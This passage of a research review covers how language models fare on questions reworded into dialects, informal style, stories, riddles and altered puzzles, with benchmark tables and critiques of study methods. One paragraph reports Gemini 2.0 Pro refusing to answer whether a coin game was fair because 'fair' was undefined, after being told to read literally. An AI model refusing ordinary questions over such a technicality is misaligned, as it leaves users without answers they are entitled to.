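The evidence on dialect is more direct, because researchers have rewritten ordinary test questions in dialect. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) converted the questions in three multiple-choice or yes-or-no benchmarks into six dialects, using software that applies grammatical rules from a database of spoken varieties of English. Speakers of several dialects, including African American, Indian and Appalachian English, had helped validate the software's output. The answers and supporting passages stayed the same. Accuracy was lower on the dialect versions in nearly all cases.

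That comparison left out questions that the rules did not alter. Unaltered questions cannot show any effect of dialect, so including many of them makes the average effect look smaller. *Trans-EnV* (2025) rewrote six benchmarks into 18 dialects and 20 varieties of English typical of second-language speakers. In most cases more than 80% of the questions changed, but that still left a sizeable number unaltered.

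*Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (2024) measured how much accuracy drops when reasoning problems are written in African American English instead of standard English. Averaged over all the models, accuracy fell by about 10% in relative terms, for example from 80% to 72%. Some of the largest drops, about 30%, were on problems that combined several kinds of reasoning. Accuracy fell less for OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, than for the other GPT models tested, but the drop was still statistically significant.

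These losses are larger than most of the losses from tidy paraphrases, but the models are from 2024 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for current models. Comparable tests with everyday questions reworded in legal language are hard to find. The experiment with typos in legal questions, described above, changed the spelling but not the register.

### Informal questions and document search

Many chatbots look up documents before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Search software finds passages that seem relevant, and the model reads them along with the question. Unusual wording can lead the search to the wrong passages, and it can also make the model misread the question.

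In *Out of Style*, Cao, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) tested both steps on four sets of factual questions. They took 5,000 questions from each set and had GPT-4o-mini make them less formal, harder to read or more polite, using three different instructions for each change. "Who is the author of Dolores Claiborne?" became "Hey, do you happen to know who wrote Dolores Claiborne? I'm kinda curious!" A question about who stars in a film became one about "which individuals have been cast in leading roles", which resembles official language. The researchers also added typos and translated questions into Afrikaans and back. They used two search programs and nine open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families.

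The search step was sensitive to wording. It was scored by how often the first five passages contained the answer. With one search program, Contriever, informal wording lowered this score by 40.41%, from about 0.25 to 0.15, on questions that people had typed into Bing. With the other, ModernBERT Embed, the score fell by 15.55% on the same questions, so the size of the drop depended heavily on the search program. Across all the question sets and both programs, translating the questions into another language and back lowered the score by 19.56%, typos by 18.51% and politeness by only 6.48%.

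The researchers also had the models answer from memory, without search. On PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works, the average relative drop in accuracy was 22.53% with search and 10.78% without it. The search step therefore seems to have added a good deal to the loss, but the models also lost accuracy when answering from memory.

The two figures do not divide the loss exactly. A model answering from memory does a different task from one that reads five passages, and it starts from a different score. A cleaner experiment would give the model the reworded question with the passages found for the original one. Any remaining loss would come from the model's reading.

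Some of the loss comes from errors in the rewritten questions rather than their style. When people checked 250 rewritten questions, 94.67% kept the original answer. If that rate holds on PopQA, changed answers could account for a noticeable part of the 10.78% loss. In one example, translation turned the ship HMS Blankney into "HMS Blankey", which would make searching harder regardless of how formal the sentence was. Strict marking made the losses look larger here too. Across the experiments with search, accuracy fell by 16.52% when a reply only had to contain the correct answer, but by 41.15% when it had to match that answer exactly.

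The experiment may also understate the effect, because every prompt contained two worked examples, one in the original wording and one in the altered style. These gave the models a sample of the altered style before the question. Users do not normally supply such examples.

### Mathematics told as a story

The best-controlled evidence on style comes from mathematics. In *From Abstract to Contextual*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) turned competition problems into stories and tested 61 models on them. The problems came from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students, and from a broader set called MATH-500.

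OpenAI's o1-mini drafted each story by matching every mathematical object to something concrete. Three experts then worked out the mathematics from the story and checked that it was equivalent to the original. They also looked for ambiguity, especially where GPT-5 or Gemini had failed. The researchers made a second, harder version that hid some numbers inside small extra problems. Those problems add work, so only the first is a fair same-answer test. Here is the accuracy of four models on the first version, in per cent.

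| Model | AIME 2024, original | As a story | AIME 2025, original | As a story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.0 | 83.3 | 90.0 | 80.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.3 | 73.3 | 83.3 | 56.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 93.3 | 70.0 | 86.7 | 73.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.2 | 67.9 | 70.0 | 54.4 |

Each year's contest has 30 problems, so GPT-5 solved two fewer problems as stories in one year and three fewer in the other, on a single run. A difference that small could be chance, but chance can't explain the overall pattern, because all fifteen commercially hosted models did worse on the 2025 stories and fourteen of them did worse on the 2024 stories. The pattern also didn't depend on one set of stories. With two more sets for the 2024 problems, GPT-5 averaged 82.2% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 68.9%.

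It is less clear that the narrative itself caused the loss. One original problem asks about three whole numbers no larger than 3⁶ whose cubes add up to a multiple of 3⁷. The story version removes a hint by writing these numbers as 729 and 2,187. A solver now has to notice that they are powers of three, which is probably the key to the problem.

Memorization may also explain some of the drop. The original problems are public and may have been in a model's training data, but the new stories could not have been. Testing plain paraphrases of the same problems, without a story, would help separate the effect of memorization from that of the story form.

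Cao, Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the errors to misreading. They took problems that three models had solved in their original form but failed when reworded, and had GPT-5 sort the errors. About 80% came from turning the text into the wrong mathematics. In one case, DeepSeek R1 read that a gear must not exceed six rotations a minute but did not infer that each rotation takes at least ten seconds.

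On ordinarily worded problems, Yoshida and colleagues found errors of understanding in only about a third of the failures. The contrast partly reflects how the researchers chose the cases. A model that has already solved the original problem can evidently do the mathematics, so its remaining errors are more likely to come from misreading. The 80% figure also combines the plain stories with the harder versions.

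In a further experiment, models had only to state the mathematical problem behind each text. GPT-5 did this correctly 81.4% of the time overall, and 85.6% of the time on problems it later solved in a separate attempt. The difference is small, so GPT-5's success at extracting a problem was only weakly related to its success at solving it. For Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, the figures were 61.6% and 79.2%, a larger gap that fits the explanation better.

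### From story to competition problem

Han, Xia and colleagues (2025) did the opposite in *Creativity or Brute Force?*. They collected difficult puzzles from Braingle, a brainteaser website where mathematical problems are usually told as stories. They excluded puzzles that had no rigorous answer, were already as short as possible or already looked like competition problems. They then chose the 30 hardest of the remaining puzzles and had OpenAI's o3 rewrite them in the style of a mathematics competition.

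The researchers checked the rewrites by hand and found 24 equivalent to the originals. They corrected small omissions, such as a missing condition, in the other six. They then gave both versions to o3, DeepSeek R1 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on R1's outputs. All three solved slightly more of the competition versions. Most results did not change, and a few wrong answers became right.

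With 30 puzzles, one extra solution raises a score by 3.3 points, so a slight gain could easily be chance. Han and colleagues first describe the gains as modest and treat them as a sign that models read formal statements better, but they conclude that the rewriting does not reliably help, which is the safer interpretation.

The result still helps separate the effect of the story from the effect of memory. These puzzles were already online as stories, so a model that relied on familiar text should have done better on the stories. Instead, results were slightly better on the competition versions. In the AIME experiment, the abstract version was the familiar one, and its advantage was larger. Together, the two results suggest that a story makes a hard mathematical problem somewhat harder to extract, and that familiarity may have enlarged the effect in the AIME experiment. *Same Task, Different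 Statement* (2026) has broader evidence on whether removing the story is a useful remedy.

### When a story helps

Programming tasks are a counter-example. In *StoryCoder*, Jang, Han and Yoo (2026) rewrote them as stories, and eleven models solved more of them, with an average relative gain of 18.7%. On tasks from Codeforces, a site for programming contests, Gemini 2.5 Flash's score rose from 60.00% to 67.55%. The gains were smaller or absent on easy tasks, and GPT-4.1-mini did slightly worse on the HumanEval benchmark.

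Besides changing the style, the stories gave the solver help with planning that the original question did not. Before writing a story, a model chose the type of algorithm the task seemed to need and a genre to suit it. It then set out the task, the constraints and the examples in three separate parts. In the main experiment, the eight open-weight models were given stories by Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was stronger than most of them. On a second set of contest tasks, those models averaged 26.36% with the original questions and 32.22% with Gemini's stories. With stories by three open-weight models, they averaged between 26.05% and 29.35%.

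The scoring also favoured varied prompts, because a model had ten attempts at each task and succeeded if any of them worked. The ordinary condition repeated the same question ten times, while the story condition used five different stories, each shown once alone and once with the original question attached. Varied prompts are more likely to produce at least one success in ten attempts, whether or not any single story is easier to follow than the original question.

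When Jang and colleagues used genres that did not suit the algorithm, performance dropped significantly. So a narrative can help when it puts scattered conditions in order and suggests a method. The AIME stories did neither, and the solver had to find the conditions before starting the mathematics.

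## Riddles, and plain questions that look like riddles

Riddles hide their answers on purpose, unlike stories that happen to obscure a problem. Some riddles describe a familiar thing indirectly, such as "What has keys but can't open locks?" (a piano). Others describe something that seems impossible, such as a cowboy who rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The explanation is that his horse is named Friday. In both cases the ordinary reading fails, and the solver has to find a non-literal one.

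A model can miss the hidden meaning of a riddle, or look for one in a plain question that merely resembles a riddle. To test for the second error, researchers use altered riddles, a kind of changed-answer test in which a few words of a well-known riddle are changed so that the trick no longer applies and a literal answer is correct. For example, one riddle asks how a cowboy can ride into town on Friday, stay three days and ride out on Friday, and the answer is that his horse is called Friday. If the altered version has him ride out on Monday, the horse's name is no longer needed to explain the dates, because Monday is three days after Friday.

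### How models do on genuine riddles

Recent models solve many of the riddles that people post online. *Puzzling-Bench* (Sharma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on the same 255 puzzles from Puzzling Stack Exchange, a website where hobbyists set puzzles for one another and each puzzle's author marks the correct answer. Of these puzzles, 89 were tagged "riddle". OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol solved 84.3% of the riddles, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 67.4%, and the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 29.2%.

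All nine models correctly answered "the letter E" to a riddle about what is at the beginning of eternity and the end of time and space. None solved a riddle about something that is gone before you know it yet goes on and on, for which the accepted answer is "pi" or "pie". GPT-6.1 Sol answered "time", which fits the clues about as well. Sharma and colleagues estimate that about 5% of the puzzles have more than one valid answer. Their scoring gives no credit for the alternatives, so the scores are probably slightly too low.

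Models also seem to settle too quickly on one answer when a riddle has several. In *Riddle Quest*, Parasa, Diwan and Srinivasa (2026) asked a model for every answer that fitted each of 20 riddles. The model often treated a riddle as having a single correct answer. On average, it found 56% of the answers on a list that their software compiled, and only 30–45% for metaphorical and poetic riddles. But the study used one unnamed model, which also gave plausible answers that were missing from the list, so the 56% partly reflects gaps in the list.

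Scores are much lower on less familiar riddles. Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Solve My Grandma's Riddle?*, collected 1,244 traditional Bangla riddles from printed books. One describes a pineapple as a parrot that comes out of the forest in a golden crown. Another uses a phrase that can mean either "lying fox" or "one-and-a-quarter fox", and one model counted 2.5 foxes instead of two. The best of nine models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, solved 29% of the riddles in its own words and 56% when given four options. Three native speakers averaged 83% on a sample of 100 riddles, also with four options.

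These results probably understate what current models can do. The models tested were small or mid-sized, dated from 2025, and were limited to answers of 64 tokens. That limit leaves little room for reasoning, which may be why asking Gemini to reason step by step cut its score on open answers from 29% to 12%. It is also unclear how far the errors came from unfamiliar riddles and how far from the models' weaker command of Bangla. *RiddleBench* by Halder, Saji and colleagues (2026) does not help here because, despite its name, it consists of exam puzzles on topics such as seating plans and family relationships.

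As with famous verse, a model may answer a famous riddle from memory. Puzzling-Bench allows a rough check of this because its puzzles are dated. All nine models did worse on puzzles of every kind posted from May 2026 onwards than on those from 2020 or earlier. GPT-6.1 Sol, whose training data ended before May 2026, fell from 76.7% to 66.7%. But there were only 56 newer puzzles, and they may be harder. Claude Opus 5.5 also lost six points on them, although its training data ran to June. Altered riddles are a better test of recall, because remembering the old answer should lower a model's score on them.

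### The Riddle Riddle experiment

The most direct comparison of genuine and altered riddles is *The Riddle Riddle*, a Princeton University study by Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026). They found 30 riddles online and rewrote each one so that a literal answer would be enough, keeping its structure and approximate length.

One of the pairs is about peaches. In the genuine riddle, there are 10 peaches, 7 "are taken away", and you now have 7. Subtraction leaves 3, but the phrase "are taken away" doesn't specify who took the peaches, and the solution is that you did. In the altered version, you have 10 peaches, 3 are taken away, and you now have 7. Since 10 − 3 = 7, the correct answer is that you kept the rest. The riddle's solution no longer works, because if you had taken the 3 peaches, you would have 3, or all 10 if you count the ones you already had.

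Fascendini and colleagues asked each of nine models every question ten times and collected 5,400 answers. They requested one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, marked the answers and classified each explanation as inventive (it used a trick or a non-literal reading), literal or unclear. A person checked 240 of these judgements and agreed closely with the model. The researchers also recruited 100 adults, who each answered three genuine and three altered riddles on paper with no time limit.

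The models got 84.9% of the genuine riddles right but only 50.7% of the altered ones. People did better on the altered riddles, getting 80.5% right, compared with 50.5% of the genuine ones. Averaging the two kinds of question would have hidden this difference, because the overall scores were almost the same, at about 68% for the models and 66% for people.

The explanations suggest that models often got altered riddles wrong because they looked for a trick. They used an inventive reading in 90.8% of these wrong answers, but that share would be high in any case, since reading an altered riddle literally rarely leads to a wrong answer. How often each group looked for a trick is more informative. Models used an inventive reading for 82.7% of genuine riddles and 49.7% of altered ones, so they responded to the change, but not enough. For people, the shares were 63.3% and 11.6%. Of people's mistakes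 on genuine riddles, 57.6% came from reading the question literally. In the rest, they looked for a trick but found one that didn't work.

### Differences between models, and the role of memory

All nine models did worse on the altered riddles, but by very different amounts. The last column shows what share of the 30 genuine riddles each model could recall almost word for word. All figures are percentages.

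| Model | Genuine riddles | Altered riddles | Riddles recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7 | 34.6 | 43 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 86.0 | 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3 | 47.0 | 30 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3 | 46.1 | 27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 43.3 | 30 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0 | 39.3 | 30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 57.4 | 10 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5 | 50.7 | 3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4 | 50.4 | 10 |

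Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on genuine riddles and the worst on altered ones, where it did much worse than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception, scoring only ten points lower on altered riddles than on genuine ones. The researchers estimate that it looked for a trick in 3.4% of its answers to altered riddles, compared with 77.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and more than a third for every other model.

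To measure recall, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of a genuine riddle's words and asked it to continue the text exactly. They had first tried 20%, which often left it unclear which riddle was meant, and 60%, which left little to complete except a stock ending such as "How is that possible?" All nine models could complete the riddle that begins "I speak without a mouth", whose answer is an echo, but there were others that no model could complete.

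Models that recalled more riddles also solved more of the genuine ones. This alone is weak evidence that they were answering from memory, because a stronger model may be better at both tasks. The researchers therefore also analyzed individual riddles, statistically accounting for differences in model ability and riddle difficulty. A model that recalled a riddle better was more likely to answer it correctly, but less likely to answer its altered twin correctly. General ability can't easily explain these opposite results.

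The effect was moderate. With each extra standard deviation of recall, the odds of a correct answer rose by 43% on the genuine riddle and fell by 24% on the altered one. A model with a 50% chance of getting each version right would move to about 59% on the genuine riddle and 43% on the altered one. A model that can recall a riddle can still detect a change to it. Gemini 3.1 Pro recalled as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 but got 86% of the altered ones right.

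### Are the altered riddles fair?

Some altered riddles still allow a clever answer. In one version of the cowboy riddle, the cowboy arrives on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Monday. "Sunday" could still be the name of his horse, with Monday being the day he leaves. Fascendini and colleagues originally planned to accept only one answer to each question, but they also accepted some alternatives that they found to be logically sound. The scores above include those alternatives. Their conclusions were the same when they accepted only one answer.

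A few of the accepted answers remain debatable. In one genuine riddle, which mentions a railroad crossing, the question is "Can you spell that without any R's?" The trick is to spell the word "that". The altered version changes the R's to T's, and the accepted answer is that this is impossible because "that" contains a T, which relies on the same trick. A solver who took the question to be about the words "Railroad Crossing", which contain no T, could reasonably answer yes and would be marked wrong. With 30 questions, one bad item can change the average by at most 3.3 points, so a few of them could not produce a gap of 34 points.

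The prompt also made it hard for a model to be cautious, because it asked for one definitive answer. A careful reply to the peaches question might give the plain sum and then mention the well-known riddle. The researchers also excluded answers when it was unclear which kind of reasoning the model had used.

A larger limitation is that no model ran in reasoning mode. Fascendini and colleagues turned it off for Qwen3.5 because its replies took too long, and they report that none of the other models used it either. The models therefore answered quickly, while people could take as long as they liked.

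### How far the comparison with people goes

The human scores come from much less data per question. Each person saw only six riddles, so about ten people answered each version of each riddle. This is enough to compare average scores for genuine and altered riddles, but not to say much about any single riddle or person.

People also had an advantage over the models. They saw genuine and altered riddles mixed together, so a person who noticed that one question was plain had reason to suspect that others were too. Each model received every question separately, with no sign that some had no trick. The models probably had the advantage on genuine riddles, many of which they had seen before. The researchers removed human answers when the person already knew the riddle, but this applied to only eight of 600. The models' lead on genuine riddles therefore doesn't show that they are better than people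 at solving new ones.

Comparisons like this can also go wrong when researchers overestimate how well people do. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well or better than humans* (2026) re-examines an earlier claim that models understand simple statements less well than people. It argues that the earlier work overestimated people and underestimated models, and that people and weaker models had trouble with the same kind of question. The Princeton team avoided one version of this problem by testing people on the same riddles.

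People make a similar mistake on some questions. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many answer "two", although the ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) compares it with how models handle an old riddle in which a boy's father dies and the surgeon treating the boy says, "He's my son." The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models kept giving that answer even when the riddle said the mother had died. The paper suggests that in both cases the question calls up a learned answer too quickly, but acknowledges that people may be less prone than models to this mistake on the surgeon riddle. In the Princeton test, models made this kind of error far more often than people did.

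### Altered puzzles in reasoning mode

Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, tested reasoning models on 97 well-known logic and mathematics puzzles that they had edited by hand to make the answers obvious.

In one original puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. Could they all end up the same colour? Each meeting changes the difference between any two colours by either 0 or 3. If all the chameleons were one colour, the other two colours would both be at zero, so the difference between those two would be zero. The differences start at 2, 2 and 4, and steps of 3 can never bring any of them to zero, so the answer is no. The edited version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. Now each purple one can meet a yellow one, and after 15 meetings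 every chameleon is maroon.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of the ten models in this comparison.

| Model | Reasoning model? | Original puzzles | Easy versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 75.3 | 19.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No | 77.3 | 48.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Yes | 87.6 | 59.8 |
| o1 | Yes | 86.7 | 59.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 93.8 | 62.9 |
| o3 | Yes | 87.6 | 74.2 |

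Reasoning models did better than the others on the easy versions, but all ten models still did worse on them than on the originals. Human markers found material from the original puzzle in many of the written solutions. Of o1's 97 solutions, 22 were wrong because they repeated the original's solution almost unchanged. Even its correct answer on the chameleons came from a faulty argument. The model applied the method for the original puzzle, found that the contradiction had disappeared, and concluded, without showing how, that all the chameleons could become one colour.

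*PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) reports a similar pattern for 11 models on 25 classic puzzles and 149 variants. The best models were almost perfect on the originals and much worse on the variants. Prompts that told them to think in a structured way narrowed the gap but did not close it. Misguided Attention is a public collection of similarly altered puzzles.

Written reasoning can lead a model back to the familiar puzzle even after the model has noticed the words that change it. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) alters a classic problem about the growth of a rabbit population so that the first pair is "permanently infertile" and the number of rabbits never changes. A model without reasoning got this right, but a reasoning model considered the literal meaning, dismissed it as trivial, assumed the rabbits were only temporarily infertile, and calculated the usual growth. This is one example, so it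 does not show how common this error is.

### Small changes to school problems

The same weakness appears in problems that look like homework. In *Recitation over Reasoning*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a test called RoR-Bench from 158 pairs of text problems in Chinese. Seventeen people collected simple problems, mostly from online puzzle collections and children's books, and changed the wording of each just enough that solving it required a different method. Changing only the numbers did not count. Other people checked that each new problem was unambiguous.

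In one problem, a boat with a speed of 15 km/h in still water sails downstream for 8 hours on a river that flows at 3 km/h. The task is to find how long the return journey takes. The boat covers (15 + 3) × 8 = 144 km downstream and returns at 15 − 3 = 12 km/h, so the return takes 12 hours. In the altered version, the boat drifts downstream for 8 hours. It moves only as fast as the river and covers 3 × 8 = 24 km, so the return takes 2 hours. OpenAI's o1 answered 12 hours to both versions. It used 18 km/h for the drifting boat without commenting on the word "drifting".

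Yan and colleagues tested 23 models, all from early 2025 or before, five times on each problem. The average score was about 52 points lower on the altered problems than on the originals. DeepSeek R1 dropped from 86.5% to 22.7%. o1 did best on the altered problems, but still dropped from 86.1% to 29.9%. Repeated attempts helped only a little, and o1 was wrong all five times on 57% of the altered problems.

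Part of the drop comes from 32 altered problems that have no solution, such as finding an odd ball with a balance that doesn't work properly. No model got more than 14% of these right. But even without these 32 problems, o1's score on the altered problems rises only to about 34%.

Reasoning appeared to help less on RoR-Bench than on the easy puzzles of Malek and colleagues. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 26.8% on the altered RoR-Bench problems without its reasoning mode and 25.1% with it. The reasoning model o1 beat GPT-4o by about 9 points on RoR-Bench but by 40 points on the easy puzzles. The reason for this difference is unclear. The tests differ in language, type of problem and marking, with GPT-4o marking the answers for RoR-Bench and people marking them for Malek and colleagues.

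### Does the model assume a typing error?

A model that answers the original riddle may be treating the changed word as a mistake. A real user who sends a famous riddle with one word changed may have meant the usual version. Answering that version without comment would then be helpful, but the test would count it as wrong.

Yan and colleagues tested whether models were mistaking the alterations for typos by assuring them that each problem was correct and telling them to follow its literal meaning. The average score on altered problems rose only from about 21% to 26%. The effect varied by model, and o1 improved from 29.9% to 41.0%. So an assumed typo may explain some of the errors, but not most of them.

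However, telling Gemini 2.0 Pro to read literally lowered its score on the original problems from 81.9% to 44.4%, because it became too strict about wording. For example, when asked whether a coin game was fair, it refused to answer because the problem had not defined "fair".

Malek and colleagues retold 64 of their easy puzzles in new settings with the same logic, so that the chameleons, for example, became fans of rival football clubs. All nine models in this comparison did better on the retold versions. GPT-4o rose from 33% to 52%, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 55% to 66%, and o3 from 75% to 80%. The resemblance to a famous puzzle had evidently kept the models from solving some problems they were able to solve. But this does not settle the matter, because a model that was correcting typos would show the same improvement, since the retold puzzle no longer looks like a misprint of a famous one.

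Even when it is reasonable to guess that the user made a typo, correcting it silently is risky because the user can't tell that the model has answered a different question. A better reply would answer the question as written and add that the usual version has a different answer.

### Is it rational to expect a trick?

Nearly every riddle on the internet has a trick. A model trained on those riddles might therefore answer any question in the same form as if it had one, much as a person expects a joke after "A man walks into a bar". On this view, the errors are statistically reasonable guesses that turn out wrong because the test is artificial.

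Fascendini and colleagues reply that it makes no difference whether we call the behaviour pattern matching or rational inference, because the models did not check whether the question needed a trick. They describe the behaviour correctly, but they don't answer the claim that it is rational.

A model that expects a riddle should revise that expectation once it has read the details. Suppose that 1,000 people ask about ten peaches, and that 990 of them want the riddle and 10 want the plain sum. Before reading the numbers, a model should expect the riddle. But in this question 3 peaches were taken and 7 are left, and someone who wanted the riddle would send that only by mistake. If 1% of the 990 made this particular mistake, about 10 people would have sent the plain version by accident and 10 on purpose, so the chances would be even. If the mistake is rarer, the plain reading is more likely.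 These numbers are invented, but they show that expecting a riddle justifies the trick answer only if the model can also assume that this mistake is fairly common.

The objection partly holds for the strangest items. Hardly anyone sincerely asks how it is possible to have 7 peaches left out of 10 after losing 3, so a reader has some reason to suspect a trick. The objection is much weaker against RoR-Bench. Its question about a drifting boat could easily appear in a textbook, and nothing in the wording suggests a trick.

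Yan and colleagues also showed nine leading models five other altered problems with their solutions before asking the real question, to signal that small changes in wording mattered. Scores rose by an average of about 10 points. Showing the original version of the same problem with its solution, together with the instruction to read literally, raised them by about 12.5 points. The best result was o1's 49.4%, far below the 86.1% it scored on the original problems without help.

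## Misleading details and irrelevant sentences

Models often get altered riddles wrong because the riddles resemble famous ones. They can also get questions wrong that don't resemble a famous one, if a detail suggests the wrong answer or someone adds an irrelevant sentence.

A salient cue is a relevant part of the question that draws the model towards a usual answer, although another part of the question rules that answer out. Suppose someone writes, "Pens cost £2 online and £3 in the shop next door. I need one to sign a form in ten minutes. Where should I buy it?" Price often settles where to buy something, but here the deadline rules out the cheaper option. An irrelevant sentence, like the shop's closing time in the sum about pens, has no bearing on the answer, so a reader only has to ignore it rather than weigh it against the rest of the question.

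### The car wash question

The best-known salient cue is the distance in a question that spread on social media in February 2026. Someone who wants to wash their car asks, "The car wash is 50 meters away. Should I walk or drive?" They should drive, because the car has to be there. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that all four chat assistants in the original post, by a Mastodon user called Kévin, recommended walking.

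In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich describes a larger trial by the software company Opper. Each model had to choose between "drive" and "walk" and explain its choice. According to felix089 in *"Car Wash" test with 53 models*, 11 of the 53 models correctly chose driving on a single run, and only five did so on all ten further runs. GPT-5 answered correctly seven times out of ten.

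People don't always get it right either. The survey company Rapidata gave 10,000 people the same choice, and 71.5% said they would drive. They answered in mobile apps instead of watching an advert, so haste may explain some of the wrong answers.

### How models weigh distance against the goal

Li and colleagues measured how strongly models preferred one answer to the other. They used seven open-weight models, whose probabilities anyone can calculate, and asked about a car wash 100 metres away in six phrasings. The models did not write a reply. The researchers added the word "Final:" after each question and compared the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" as the next word:

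score = log *p*(walk) − log *p*(drive)

The score is positive when "walk" is more likely than "drive", negative when it is less likely, and zero when the two are equally likely. At a score of 2.2, "walk" is about nine times as likely as "drive", and at 13.8 it is about a million times as likely.

Six of the seven models favoured walking in every phrasing, with average scores from 2.2 to 13.8. GPT-OSS-120B, the largest model, favoured driving in every phrasing, with an average of −2.4. Larger models did not always do worse, though, and Qwen3-14B favoured walking much more strongly than the smaller Qwen3-8B.

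The researchers then varied the distance in 14 steps from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. Driving to the car wash is correct at every distance. For comparison, they asked the same models about going out for coffee, where it makes sense to walk if the shop is near and drive if it is far.

In all seven models, the car wash scores fell with distance much as the coffee scores did, but from a lower starting point. The correlation between the two curves ranged from 0.80 to 0.97. If a model had first inferred that the car had to be at the car wash, distance would not have mattered, and its car wash scores would have formed a flat line below zero.

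| Model | Car wash score at 10 m | Coffee score at 10 m | Average gap between curves | Drives to car wash from | Drives to coffee from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +12.8 | +26.7 | −10.1 | 1 km | 10 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +5.0 | +13.8 | −4.9 | 200 m | 1 km |
| Qwen3-14B | +11.8 | +17.8 | −7.1 | 500 m | 3 km |
| Qwen3-32B | +4.9 | +8.4 | −2.9 | 2 km | 5 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +2.4 | +6.1 | −2.4 | 1 km | 3 km |
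| GPT-OSS-20B | +2.7 | +4.6 | −2.0 | 3 km | never |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −2.1 | +0.9 | −2.5 | 10 m | 500 m |

The gap between the curves shows that the goal affects the answer. Every model was less inclined to recommend walking to the car wash than to the coffee shop. But a short distance can outweigh the goal. Qwen3-4B had the largest gap and still recommended walking, because it favoured walking so strongly to begin with. GPT-OSS-120B's gap was about as small as Qwen3.5-27B's, but it answered correctly because it only slightly preferred walking even for coffee 10 metres away.

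A model can also give the right answer for a poor reason. The six failing models all recommended driving once the car wash was far enough away, so someone who asked only about a car wash five kilometres away would find all seven models correct.

The gap is less constant than Li and colleagues suggest. For Qwen3-8B it is 8.8 at 10 metres but averages 4.9 over all distances, so the goal had more effect when the car wash was close. A falling curve is not necessarily a mistake. GPT-OSS-120B favoured driving at every distance, and a person who knows the car must be there might also feel surer about driving ten kilometres than ten metres. The scores measure the model's immediate answer, before it has written any reasoning.

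Two similar questions, about a petrol station 50 metres away and a tyre shop 80 metres away, gave much the same curves. Across all three questions, the six failing models preferred the correct answer on only 9 of 108 prompts. The tyre question is a doubtful test because the user has a flat tyre, and Li and colleagues elsewhere use driving on a flat tyre as an example of a plan with an unmet condition.

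Cues other than distance misled the models less. When one business was cheaper but could not provide the service, five of six models chose the suitable business at every price tested for the cheaper one.

### Caution can look like understanding

To see how common such errors are, Li and colleagues wrote 142 everyday questions in which an unstated condition rules out the obvious choice. Fourteen models answered 84.2% correctly on average. They averaged 61.5% on questions where an object had to be at the destination, as in the car wash question, and between 81.7% and 93.3% on the other kinds. In 19 scenarios with several versions, accuracy rose from 70.0% with the strongest cue to 84.3% with the weakest.

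A model that always chooses the more cautious option would score perfectly on such questions without understanding them. Li and colleagues therefore built a test of 100 pairs in which a small edit removes the condition and changes the sensible choice. In one pair, "couch" becomes "lamp", so the object is no longer too heavy to carry.

The researchers ran this test on ten models in July 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly every time the condition applied, but it acted as if there were a condition in 18% of trials without one. The other models made this mistake in 12% to 39% of trials. People made it in about 10%, but that figure understates how often people make the mistake, because the researchers kept only questions on which the same people had largely agreed.

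Questions of the car wash type, in which an object has to be at the destination, remained the hardest. Together, the ten models answered 73% of them correctly, compared with at least 92% for every other kind of condition. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got all the car wash questions right, while GPT-5.4 got 47%.

### Salience bias

In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) call this kind of error salience bias. A model works with the prominent details of a request, especially numbers, and overlooks an unstated condition. Their benchmark, SaliTrap, has 1,145 requests that cannot be carried out as described, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, using a lighter 50 metres under water or paying with a photograph of banknotes. The requests contain six numbers on average, such as prices or times, which can prompt the model to calculate.

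A model passed only if it pointed out the problem and did not provide a plan or calculation. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 54.8% of the time, and eight models passed less than 30% of the time. Some failing replies mentioned the problem but still provided a plan or calculation. The table shows both kinds of reply for five models, as percentages of all requests.

| Model | Objected and stopped | Noticed but carried on | Total |
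|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.8 | 13.5 | 68.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.5 | 21.7 | 67.2 |
| GLM-5.1 | 27.1 | 44.0 | 71.1 |
| Kimi K2 | 23.9 | 42.4 | 66.3 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 8.8 | 23.8 | 32.6 |

The first four models noticed the problem about equally often and differed mainly in what they did next. Carrying on after noticing it is a fault if the user acts on the plan, but a different one from failing to notice.

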